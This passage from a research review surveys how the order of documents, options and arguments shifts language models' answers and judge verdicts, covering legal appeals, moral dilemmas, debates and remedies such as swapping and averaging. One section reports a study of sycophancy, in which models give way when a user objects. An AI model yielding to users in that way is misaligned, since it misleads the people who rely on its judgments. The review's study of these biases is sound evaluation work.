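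The estimate from Igoe and colleagues may be low for real disputes, because reversing two opposing documents moves both, and each can gain or lose influence. In their separate test of how well models add up opposing results, Claude Opus 5 missed the correct sum by 1.55 decibans, more than five times its position bias. Combining evidence therefore seems to be a bigger problem for this model than sensitivity to order.

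In the older models, repetition and position had effects of similar size. Replacing distinct documents with paraphrases changed 6 to 12 more answers per hundred, and reversing two pages produced accuracy gaps of 2 to 19 points. This comparison is rough, because one experiment had documents on both sides and the other had documents on only one. Both effects were well below the 49-point gap between a correct page and an incorrect one.

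### When the last document wins

Other experiments show that the direction of the bias depends on the material. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven open models two descriptions of a changing risk score, one as a series of numbers and one in words. The descriptions pointed to opposite predictions, and only one was right. The models were generally more accurate when the right description came last.

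The effect was strongest when past observations conflicted with an outside tool's forecast, which was always wrong. When the forecast came after the observations, Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 2 often scored close to zero, although they could predict almost perfectly from the observations alone. Putting the observations last improved accuracy substantially.

Qwen3-8B, one of the models in this experiment, is also the model that consistently followed the first health page. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, it also did better when the correct evidence came first. So it isn't safe to say that Qwen3-8B has a primacy bias in general, even if it has one when reading pairs of documents.

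The subject matter might explain the difference. People usually report measurements in chronological order, so a model could have learned to treat whatever comes last as the most recent. In a separate test with dated sources, Carletti and colleagues found that models were more reliable at following the newer source than at discounting one marked as incomplete or corrupted. They still generally did better when the newer source came last.

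The position of the question is another possible explanation. The question came before the documents in the health and GroupQA prompts and after the evidence in this one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, put the question last and still found primacy.

Fitch tested Google's small Gemma 4-e4b on pairs of short statements that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two approaches to managing projects. A model may prefer one of the words wherever it appears, so Fitch used four versions of each prompt. Each word appeared once in every combination of first or second place and older or newer source. The position effect is the average preference for a word when it comes second minus the average when it comes first. The subtraction cancels the model's general preference for the word and the effect of the source's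 age, since both averages include them equally.

The first statement had the advantage in all ten formats that Fitch tried. Reversing the order changed the odds between the two recommended words by a factor of 1.4 to 5.9, depending on the format (about 1.5 to 7.7 decibans). The effect was largest when the statements had neutral headings and identical wording apart from the recommended word, possibly because the model then had little else to choose by.

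Describing one source as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update had more influence than order. Its effect was about four times as large as that of order in the format Fitch considers cleanest, but only about two and a half times as large in a similar format that repeated a short phrase. The study covers one model and thirteen pairs of words, all from project management, but it shows that one model can have a small or large position bias depending on how someone phrases the same disagreement.

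## How much does order change the verdict of a model acting as judge?

When a model judge compares two answers, arguments or parties, reversing their order rarely changes the verdict if one side is clearly better, but often changes it if the two are close. Which position the judge favours depends on the model and the task. In the legal experiment by Suttle and Lillis, where every case had divided real judges, twelve of the twenty set-ups showed a preference for one position, and most of those favoured the party presented second.

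### Close contests change most

In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found that strong models agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, but that their verdicts could depend on which answer came first. Peiyi Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and GPT-3.5 the second. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), Lin Shi and colleagues later found that position bias was strongest when the two answers were nearly equal in quality, and that it did not depend on the difference in their lengths.

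Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied the difficulty of the choice. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two possible answers shown in both orders. In the easiest version, the prompt included a passage that contained the right answer. A harder version left out the passage. In the hardest version, neither answer was related to the question.

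They also used two sets of real comparisons. WebGPT contains pairs of long answers that a language model wrote and people scored for quality. Winning Arguments comes from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Each pair has one reply that persuaded the original poster and a similar reply that did not.

The table shows each model's accuracy with the better answer first minus its accuracy with the better answer second, in percentage points. A positive number means that the model favoured first place. (With two irrelevant answers, "better" is just an arbitrary label for one of them.)

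| Model | Passage included | No passage | Two irrelevant answers | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9 | +37 | +54 | +47 | −35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1 | +3 | −18 | +17 | −52 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2 | +15 | +35 | +30 | −49 |
| Gemini 2 | +2 | −7 | −27 | −5 | −30 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1 | −12 | +42 | +28 | −64 |

Four of the five models had almost no bias when the prompt included the passage. Bias grew in all five when the passage was removed, and grew again when both answers were irrelevant. Labruna and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but three levels of difficulty with no numerical scale can't show that.

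Some of the larger gaps also reflect unusable responses. Without the passage, Llama 3.1 8B gave no clear choice on 27% of questions when the wrong answer came first and on 7% when the right answer came first. That difference could account for about half of the model's 37-point gap.

### The favoured place varies

On Winning Arguments, all five models favoured the second reply, including three that had favoured the first answer on WebGPT by 28 points or more. Gemma 3 12B picked the second reply in both orders for at least 52% of the pairs. Averaged over both orders, the models picked the persuasive reply only 50% to 62% of the time, so position affected their choices much more than persuasiveness did.

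Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models learned from online discussions, where a later comment often improves on or rebuts an earlier one. That is plausible, but the Reddit test differed from the others in several ways. Its prompt was worded differently and left out the original post, so the models had to judge which reply was more persuasive without knowing whose opinion it was meant to change. A model that could see the post might find the choice easier and depend less on order.

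The quality of the options can also affect whether a model favours the first or the second. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between paint colours for a child's room and between job applicants' CVs. They sorted the options into four levels of quality and compared only options from the same level. The models tended to pick the first option when both were from the best level and the second when both were from the worst. The preference switched at different levels in different models. With CVs, Llama 3 8B favoured the first option in the top two levels, while the other models did so only in the top one.

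With three options, the models again favoured the first when all three were good. When the options were weaker, they favoured a later position, sometimes the middle. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle option from three plain colours, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 83% of the time with the harshest colours. In one group of colours, however, Llama 3 8B never chose the middle option and chose the first and last equally often.

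A model that takes the first acceptable option would behave roughly like this, since it would stop at the first of several good options and pass over the first of several bad ones. This is only a guess at the mechanism. The three models are also old, and colours and CVs are very different from competing arguments.

### How strong can the preference be?

*BayesJudge* offers a way to put a number on a judge's preference. Suppose a judge compares summaries A and B. Let θ stand for how much better A is, and β for the judge's preference for whichever summary comes first. Then:

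log(odds of choosing A over B, with A first) = 2θ + 2β

log(odds of choosing A over B, with A second) = 2θ − 2β

Adding the two lines leaves only θ, and subtracting them leaves only β.

If the summaries are equally good, θ is zero, and the odds in favour of the first are e²ᵝ. A negative β means that the judge prefers the second. Three judges compared news summaries in both orders at temperature zero:

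| Judge | β | Odds in favour of the second of two equal summaries | Second won both times | First won both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 110 to 1 | 794 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 3.1 to 1 | 273 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 1.2 to 1 | 68 | 38 |

The paper describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively free of position bias because the margin of error for its β includes zero. But the counts suggest a small preference for the second summary. If the model had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 68 to 38 would occur only about 0.5% of the time.

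### Breaking a tie or overriding a preference

A judge that picks the first option in both orders may have no preference and be using position to break the tie. It is more serious if the judge prefers one option and the order makes it choose the other. Yin and colleagues point out that a single pair of verdicts, one in each order, can't separate these possibilities, because the judge picks whichever option comes first in either case.

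They illustrate this with a model that values option A at 5.0 and option B at 5.1 and gives whichever comes first a bonus of 0.2. With A first, A wins by 5.2 to 5.1. With B first, B wins by 5.3 to 5.0. The model seems indifferent, although it prefers B. With random noise of between −0.4 and 0.4 added to the first option's score, A wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and B wins 87.5% of the time when it does. Over both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference.

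Raising the temperature adds this kind of noise to a real model. At temperature zero, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and colour quality. At temperature one, they showed a significant preference for particular colours in eight of the twelve. So in at least those eight, order had been overriding real preferences.

Most of these preferences may have been slight, since enough repetitions can reveal even a trivial one. In the example, the model loses only 0.1 by choosing A over B. But in one case with CVs, a model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other, so if it had always taken the first CV, it would often have rejected the candidate it preferred.

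### The preference for longer answers

Model judges also tend to give longer answers higher scores, which is a separate bias from order. A judge that always picks the longer answer picks the same one in both orders, so its flip rate is zero and its first-shown pick rate is 50%. Comparing the two orders therefore can't detect a preference for length, and averaging over them can't remove it. The two biases are easy to confuse when each pair appears in only one order, because a preference for length looks like recency bias if the longer answer usually comes second.

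Suttle and Lillis limited each legal argument to 300 words, which reduces the role of length, but some arguments still contained more separate points than others. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode favoured the side with more points in 58.8% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro, with the smaller of its two reasoning budgets, favoured the side with fewer points in 57.4%. The win rates showed no clear preference in twelve of the twenty set-ups. The number of points is only a rough guide to length, and the models that wrote more points may also have written better or worse arguments in other ways.

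### Order matters even for a single text

Order can affect a judge's scores even when it scores one text at a time. Xu and colleagues tested six open models that scored texts from 1 to 5 using a written rubric, and found that the order of the rubric affected the scores.

In one test, researchers rearranged a rubric's descriptions of five scores so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge without position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the first and last positions close to 20% of the time each.

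In another experiment, the prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance. Moving a criterion up or down the list significantly changed its scores in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the model and the texts, and the largest gap was 0.80 points.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the order of the score descriptions changed which of four answers came top. When they replaced scores from one fixed order with averages over ten orders, the top answer changed on 15% to 41% of questions. Some of these changes may be broken ties rather than reversals. A judge using one order at temperature zero gives whole-number scores, so two answers can easily tie for first, while averages over ten orders would usually separate them. This would explain why the top answer changed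 about as often for GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no position bias, as for the other judges.

### Fifteen divided appeals

The legal experiment comes closest to weighing sincere arguments on a contested question. To test order, Suttle and Lillis took the trials in which GPT-4o had written one side's argument and GPT-5.1 the other's, and reran them with the order of the parties reversed. They chose this pairing because it had the largest gap in persuasiveness, which makes an effect of order hardest to find. If order changes close verdicts most often, as other studies suggest, more verdicts would have changed with better-matched advocates.

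The published percentages imply 116 trials for most set-ups. The table gives each model's flip rate with less and more reasoning. The last two columns count the changed verdicts with more reasoning, split by which party won both times.

| Model | Flip rate, less reasoning | Flip rate, more reasoning | First-shown party won both times | Second-shown party won both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.4% | 18.1% | 3 | 18 |
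| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13.8% | 17.2% | 11 | 9 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 16.4% | 24.1% | 22 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.8% | 25.9% | 4 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 21.6% | 2 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.1% | 27.2% | 15 | 16 |
| GPT-5-nano | 57.8% | 31.0% | 23 | 13 |
| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 35.4% | 37.9% | 11 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.4% | 31.0% | 27 | 9 |

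The five larger models, at the top of the table, changed 11% to 26% of their verdicts, and the five smaller ones changed 22% to 58%. With 116 trials, a flip rate of 18% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

More reasoning greatly reduced the flip rate of GPT-5-nano but not of the other models. In seven of the ten, the flip rate was higher with more reasoning, though mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. The comparison may understate the value of reasoning, because the prompt told every model to think step by step, so even models with their reasoning mode off could write out some reasoning before the verdict.

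Suttle and Lillis report a significant position bias in eight of their judges, but their table supports this for only seven. The eighth, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the party shown first in 51.3% of verdicts, a difference from 50% that chance could easily produce.

The published test is also too cautious. Its figures match a calculation that treats the two verdicts in each trial as independent. But when the same party wins in both orders, each position wins once, so only changed verdicts can reveal a preference for one position. If the judge has no such preference, the changed verdicts should split about evenly between the positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning changed 21 verdicts, and in 18 of them the party shown second won both times. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.15% of the time, yet the published test gives a probability of 5.7% and does not count this judge as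 biased.

Twelve of the twenty set-ups show a significant preference by the same calculation. Eight favour the party shown second: both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, plus Mistral Small and Magistral Small. Four favour the party shown first: both versions of Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek 3.1 with reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning. One false positive in twenty tests would be normal, and two of the twelve results are close to the significance threshold. The trials also reuse fifteen cases, so they are not fully independent.

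The preference could matter a great deal if a court always used the same order. If appellants and respondents had equally good cases on average, and the court always showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 the appellant's argument first, appellants would win about 435 of every 1,000 cases at the rate in these trials. They would win about 565 if their arguments always came second.

### How much of this is noise?

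The only baseline for noise in the legal experiment comes from prompts without arguments, which may leave a model more or less certain than two opposing arguments would. Comparing how often changed verdicts favour the first-shown and second-shown party avoids this problem, because noise should favour neither. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning, the party shown second won in both orders in 15 more trials than the party shown first did. Order therefore probably changed the verdict in roughly 13% of trials or more, whatever the right estimate of noise. The same comparison shows an order effect for Magistral Small and for Qwen3-32B without reasoning. Noise could explain how often their verdicts changed, but not why the changed verdicts went mostly to the party shown second.

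In the eight set-ups without a clear preference, the evidence for an order effect is much weaker and depends on the baseline. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the highest flip rate of all, at 58%, but tossing a coin for every verdict would produce 50%, and with 116 trials the difference could be chance. The model may have been undecided between the arguments. Rerunning the prompts with the arguments in the same order would show whether it was.

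Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They gave each model a single argument against the answer it had reached when shown no arguments. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its answer 82% of the time. Yet when it read arguments from both sides, it was among the judges least affected by which advocate had written them. It seems to accept almost any argument but to have trouble telling which of two is better.

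The large commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 changed their answers only 7% to 19% of the time after reading one opposing argument, and they also had some of the lowest flip rates. Judges that rely more on their own view of a case are less swayed by order. A low flip rate is therefore not always a good sign, because a judge that ignored both parties' arguments would never change its verdict when they swapped places, but it would not give either one a fair hearing.

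The advocate's skill usually affected the verdict more than a fixed preference for one position in the order. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the stronger won between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. Advocates in the favoured position never won more than about 65% of verdicts.

### The order of arguments and the order of names

Bessis and colleagues distinguish two things that researchers often call order effects. A model may favour an answer because of its place in a list of options, or the order of the evidence may change how the model combines it. The legal trials mix the two. The prompt ended with a question that named both parties and asked which should prevail, and reversing the order of the parties' arguments also reversed their names in that question. Some models may therefore have favoured the first or last name in the question rather than the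 first or last argument. Swapping only the names, with the arguments kept in place, would show whether they did.

The format of the answer may also matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured whichever side or summary came second, but far more strongly with summaries than in the legal trials. It was told to answer with only a single letter when comparing summaries, and to reason step by step in the legal trials. The material also differed, so the weaker bias in the legal trials may not be due to the reasoning.

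### When should the order of a debate matter?

The last speaker in a debate can answer everyone else without being answered. A judge that favours the side that spoke last may be biased, or it may be giving credit for points that the other side left unanswered.

Evidence about bias therefore has to come from cases where neither side answers the other. The Reddit pairs are close to this because both replies respond to the original post. All five models favoured the second reply. In Bessis and colleagues' criminal cases, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also gave more weight to whichever evidence came last. But the legal trials showed preferences in both directions, so favouring what comes last is common but not universal among models.

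Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, studied debates in which arguments attack or support one another. The debates came from the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men* and DebatePedia, an online collection of debates. Models read the arguments as a numbered list and ranked them by strength. The researchers compared each ranking with one from a formula that starts every argument at the same strength, lowers it for each attack and raises it for each supporting argument. Stronger attacks lower it more, so an argument regains some strength if another argument undermines its attacker.

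They then shuffled the debates without changing which arguments attacked or supported which. The formula gives the same ranking in any order, because it uses only those links. Llama 3 70B, the only model in this test, matched the formula's ranking less closely after the shuffle in eleven of twelve comparisons, which covered six prompting methods on each of the two sets of debates. On average, the correlation between the two rankings fell by 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With the best prompt on DebatePedia, it fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

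Sanayei and colleagues conclude that models rely more on the flow of a conversation than on its underlying logical structure. However, the prompt did not state how the arguments were linked, so the model had to infer this, and the order of a conversation helps show who is answering whom. A person would also find a shuffled debate harder to follow. The lower scores may therefore come from misreading the structure rather than from favouring arguments in particular positions.

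The shuffling method may have made the task even harder. It used a topological sort, which orders items so that every link points the same way. The researchers' links run from an attacking or supporting argument to its target. Unless they reversed the links first, a standard sort would put every reply before the argument it answers, so the model may have read each debate roughly backwards.

In a chronological debate, position can also be a reasonable clue to an argument's strength. The last argument has no replies, so it keeps its full starting strength under the formula, while attacks may have weakened earlier ones. A model that gave later arguments some extra weight would often agree with the formula, even without working out which arguments replied to which.

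A fairer test would specify in the text which other argument each argument attacks or supports before shuffling the list. Any change in the ranking beyond the usual variation between runs would then be an error.

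## Do order effects carry over from one model to another?

Almost every model that researchers have tested shows an order effect on some task, but the direction and size vary with the model, the task, the language and the wording of the question. Saying that an effect carries over to another model could mean that the other model also has an order effect, that it favours the same position, that its effect is about as large, or that its answers change with the order in the same cases. There is good evidence for the first claim but little for the other three.

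### From 1.7 billion parameters to more than a trillion

Li and colleagues ran the widest comparison by size. They tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For the English exam questions, they tried four prompts. Two asked for an immediate answer and two told the model to think step by step, in each case with or without five solved examples. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions of the correct option:

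| Model | Direct | Direct, with examples | Step by step | Step by step, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

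Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias, but the table supports this mainly for the smallest model. When the models answered directly without examples, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than its smaller predecessor. With about 14,000 questions at each position, these differences are too big to be due to chance.

The prompt mattered at least as much as size. Adding solved examples to the direct prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points, and Qwen3-1.7B's score fell by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from (A) to (B). The correct answers in the examples may have been unevenly split between the letters, which could have taught the models to prefer one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples lowered the gap in six of the eight models and left all eight between 1.5 and 5.1 points. But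 the prompt that combined reasoning and examples gave GPT-5.2 its largest gap and five other models their smallest.

In the document task, only Qwen3-1.7B's gap in English was larger than chance could easily produce. Small gaps are not surprising, because the other nineteen documents were random and so easier to dismiss than the search results in the 2023 experiment. Most models did best with the right document near the beginning or the end, whereas in the exam they generally did best when the correct option came first. So the pattern changed with the task even within one set of models.

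### Languages

Li and colleagues repeated the exam in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, using the step-by-step prompt without examples. GPT-5.2's gap rose from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic but less than 4 in each of the other four languages, and Qwen3-30B's largest gap was 27.5 points, in Japanese. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 4 points in all five languages. These tests used about 1,400 questions per position, so chance could explain a gap of 2 or 3 points but not one of 20.

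No single language was the worst for every model, so adding a fixed adjustment for each language to a model's English result would not predict its results in the other languages. Some of the extreme gaps may reflect the scoring, which required an exact match with the correct letter. A model could appear to have a position bias if it used an unexpected answer format more often at some positions.

In *Beyond Early-Token Bias*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the model from that of the language more directly. They gave five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions in English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese, and put the relevant passage first, in the middle or last among five. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek 7B's accuracy averaged 69.6% when the passage came first and 75.6% when it came last. Llama 3.1 8B did better when the passage came first,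 averaging 80.8% compared with 74.8% when it came last. The other three models' accuracy varied by no more than 2 points.

Averaged over the models, position changed accuracy by less than 3 points in every language. Because this average combines models with opposite biases, each model could still have a substantial bias. Menschikov and colleagues conclude that position bias depends more on the model than on the language. Their results fit this conclusion, although the English and Russian questions came from different datasets than the rest.

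They also report that Qwen2.5 7B consistently favours late passages. But with the plain prompt, its advantage for the last passage over the first was only half a point. The prompt can also change the size of the effect. When every passage, including the right one, carried a relevance score of zero, Llama's 6-point gap grew to almost 17 points.

### One model, opposite directions

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that OpenAI's gpt-5-mini favoured the first option in one question format and the last in another. They were mainly studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way when a user disagrees. Each model read short first-person accounts and judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly or acceptably. They then replayed the conversation, with or without an objection from the user, and asked for the verdict again in one of three formats. They varied the order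 of the options in this last question, which let them measure the effect of order separately.

When gpt-5-mini wrote a free reply ending in a verdict, order shifted its answers by up to 15.8 points towards the option listed first. When it had to answer yes or no, the shift was up to 23.3 points towards the option listed last. When it had to choose between two lettered verdicts, the shift was up to 12.9 points, also towards the option listed last. The cases and the judgment were the same in all three formats.

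Most of the other models showed little effect. Twenty of 90 combinations in the audit had a clear order effect, compared with the four or five expected by chance, and most of these came from gpt-5-mini. The newer gpt-6-astra showed none, but it changed its verdict for any reason in only 2 of 24,000 replays of its usual answers, so order was unlikely to change its verdict in these cases.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models in 23 set-ups on moral dilemmas. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it, with either "yes" or "no" listed first. A consistent model should answer yes to one version and no to the other. Varying the order of the two options shows whether a model favors one of the words or the position in which it appears.

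A preference for the word "no" can look identical to a preference for whichever answer comes last, so it matters to separate them. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a combined bias of 0.91, of which 0.70 came from a preference for "no" and 0.21 from a preference for the last answer. The 0.21 means that the model gave an answer 21 percentage points less often when it was printed first. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was 33 points.

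Every sizable position effect in the Claude models favoured the last answer, while both Gemini set-ups favoured the first. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also favoured the second party in the legal trials, and Claude Opus 5 gave slightly more weight to later results when judging hypotheses. The Claude models' lean towards later options is the clearest sign so far of a pattern shared within a model family, but it isn't reliable enough to use as a rule. The older Claude 3 Haiku tended to pick the first of two good options, and Huang found that changing the answer labels could reverse a model's direction. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite leaned one way with "yes" and "no" and the other way with neutral labels such as A and B.

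### Why exams show small effects and stories show large ones

The small English gaps for large models seem to conflict with a benchmark from Lech Mazur (2026), in which model judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. At its launch in April 2026, the median model changed its verdict on 45% of the pairs on which it gave decisive answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%. The lowest among the 27 models then listed was 19.8%, for Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). After the benchmark grew to 36 models, the median rate was 41.3%, and the models chose the version shown first in an average of 64.3% of their verdicts.

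Random variation between runs can't explain a flip rate above 50% or the average preference for the version shown first. A model with both the typical flip rate and the typical preference would choose the first-shown version both times on about 35% of pairs, and the second-shown version both times on about 6%.

The results are compatible because order matters most when the options are close in quality. Two light edits of a story are almost equally good, but a model that can answer an exam question will usually choose the correct option wherever it appears.

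A rough calculation shows how knowing most of the answers can shrink the effect of a model's order preference. A model that gives 64.3% of its verdicts to the first version chooses it 1.8 times as often as the second. Suppose a model with the same preference knows the answers to 80% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, choosing the first option 1.8 times as often as each of the others. It will guess correctly 37.5% of the time when the right option comes first and 20.8% of the time when it comes anywhere else. Over the whole exam, its accuracy will be only 3.3 points higher when the right option comes first, a gap well within the range for large models in English.

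Huang's results support this explanation. Each model rated the two courses of action in every dilemma on a numerical scale, which gave a separate measure of how strongly it favoured one. The effects of wording and position were largest where the ratings were nearly equal and almost disappeared where the model clearly favoured one side. Tamba (2026) tested models from four companies on every possible order of the answers and makes the same argument about exam scores in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*. The Italian questions described earlier showed a similar pattern.

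Order can still matter when a question has a checkable answer. The health questions had accepted answers, but order affected the models' responses because the two pages gave reasons to accept either answer.

The quality of the competing options also can't explain all the differences between models. Lin Shi and colleagues' *Judging the Judges*, which covered 15 judges and 22 tasks in more than 150,000 evaluations, found that position bias varied with both the judge and the task. Progress won't necessarily remove this bias, since newer models had stronger biases than their predecessors in the query-timing study.

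### Does reasoning help on both kinds of task?

Li and colleagues describe models in reasoning mode as almost immune to position bias, based on results from DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. In the document task, reasoning mode made both models' accuracy more even across positions. On exam questions, only V3.2's results really test the claim, because V4 already had almost no bias when it reasoned step by step with the mode off. Reasoning mode also lowered V4's exam score, perhaps because the model reasoned too much about simple questions.

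To see why reasoning helped, they examined 65 document questions on which V3.2 did better with reasoning on. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them. In another 18, it had cited relevant documents but missed the most relevant one. The other 22 had no clear explanation. Comparing documents more carefully could therefore account for about two-thirds of the improvement on those questions.

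The evidence is more mixed for close judgments. In the legal trials, more reasoning greatly reduced the flip rate of only one model in ten. In Huang's dilemmas, maximum reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's position effect from 13 points to 2 but left its preference for one of the answer words. More reasoning weakened GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict, while position accounted for a larger share of the remaining bias.

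One likely reason for the difference is that careful reasoning about an exam question should lead to the same answer in either order, while equally careful reasoning about a divided appeal can lead to different verdicts. Reasoning may also make a model more decisive without making it less sensitive to order on cases that remain close. Claude Opus 5 showed only small biases at maximum reasoning, but it was so decisive on these dilemmas that Huang could not tell whether its biases would stay small on closer ones.

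Models can do little or no reasoning even when a reasoning setting is on. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, and Claude Sonnet 5 produced none on 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. A comparison of two settings can therefore show no benefit from reasoning just because the model hardly reasoned in either.

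### Do the same cases flip?

If order mostly changes close verdicts, a case that flips in one model should flip in another only if it is close for both. Huang and Zhang measured closeness by asking each model for its verdict on every account 21 times. The models largely agreed on which actions were more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.92 between the shares of "acceptable" verdicts for a typical pair of models.

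They agreed much less about which accounts were close. The correlation between two models' lists of close cases was typically only 0.25. For example, if each model found 24 of the 240 accounts close, a correlation of 0.25 would mean that about eight were on both lists, compared with two or three by chance. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns uncertainty rather than flips caused by order, but it suggests that a list of order-sensitive cases found with one model would leave out most of those that affect another.

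### Comparing the tasks

The sizes in this table use different measures, so they are comparable only where the measure is the same.

| Task | Models | Favoured position | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English exam questions, step by step without examples | Eight, from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters | Usually the first option | Accuracy gap of 1.5 to 5.1 points |
| One right document among twenty, in English | The same eight | Usually both ends | Accuracy gap of 2.1 to 6.8 points |
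| One right passage among five, in five languages | Five with 7 or 8 billion parameters | First or last, depending on the model | Accuracy gap of 1 to 6 points |
| Two health pages that disagree | Six open models | First | Accuracy gap of 2 to 19 points; flip rate of 11% to 25% |
| Divided legal appeals | Ten pairs of set-ups with less and more reasoning | Second in eight set-ups, first in four, unclear in eight | Flip rate of 11% to 58% |
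| Moral dilemmas, yes or no | Three Claude models without reasoning | Last | Shift of 13 to 33 points |
| Moral verdicts in three formats | gpt-5-mini | First or last, depending on the format | Shift of up to 23 points |
| Two edits of one story | 36 models | First, on average | Median flip rate of 41% |

Anyone adopting a new model would need to measure the flip rate and the favoured position again, using material about as closely balanced as the real cases. The test should use the same language, question format, answer labels and reasoning setting as the real task, and record how much the model actually reasons. It should also repeat some runs without changing the order, because noise differs between models.

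The test is worth repeating even without a new version, because a commercial model can change while keeping its name. When Huang and Zhang sent identical prompts to gemini-3.5-flash a second time, one measure of how often it gave way to users had fallen by 29 points. Such changes seem uncommon, though. In a separate check a month later, only 2 of 41 comparisons showed a clear difference.

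## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

For users of commercial models, the most dependable remedy is to ask the question in more than one order and average the results. This at least doubles the number of calls, and it removes only bias that affects every argument equally. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can make its output fully independent of order by changing how it processes the prompt, though this may reduce accuracy or speed. Telling a model to ignore order barely reduces the bias and can make it worse.

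### Swapping and averaging

Suppose argument A has a true advantage over argument B of 0.4 in log-odds, and the model adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever argument comes first:

| | Log-odds for A | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 0.80 |
| A second | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.4 | 0.60 |

Averaging the log-odds cancels the bias. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.58, which is slightly too close to 0.5, and the error grows with the bias. Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for the second of two news summaries was 4.7 in log-odds. With a bias that large, averaging the probabilities would put A at 0.504 and nearly erase its advantage.

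Averaging log-odds requires the model's probability for each answer. If a commercial interface doesn't provide it, users have to estimate it by running each order many times. With only one verdict per order, a simple rule is to declare a winner if the same argument wins in both orders, and a tie otherwise. In this example, A would win 28% of the time, B would win 13%, and 59% would be ties.

Such a tie conceals instability. Reporting these cases as changed verdicts would at least tell readers that the model contradicted itself.

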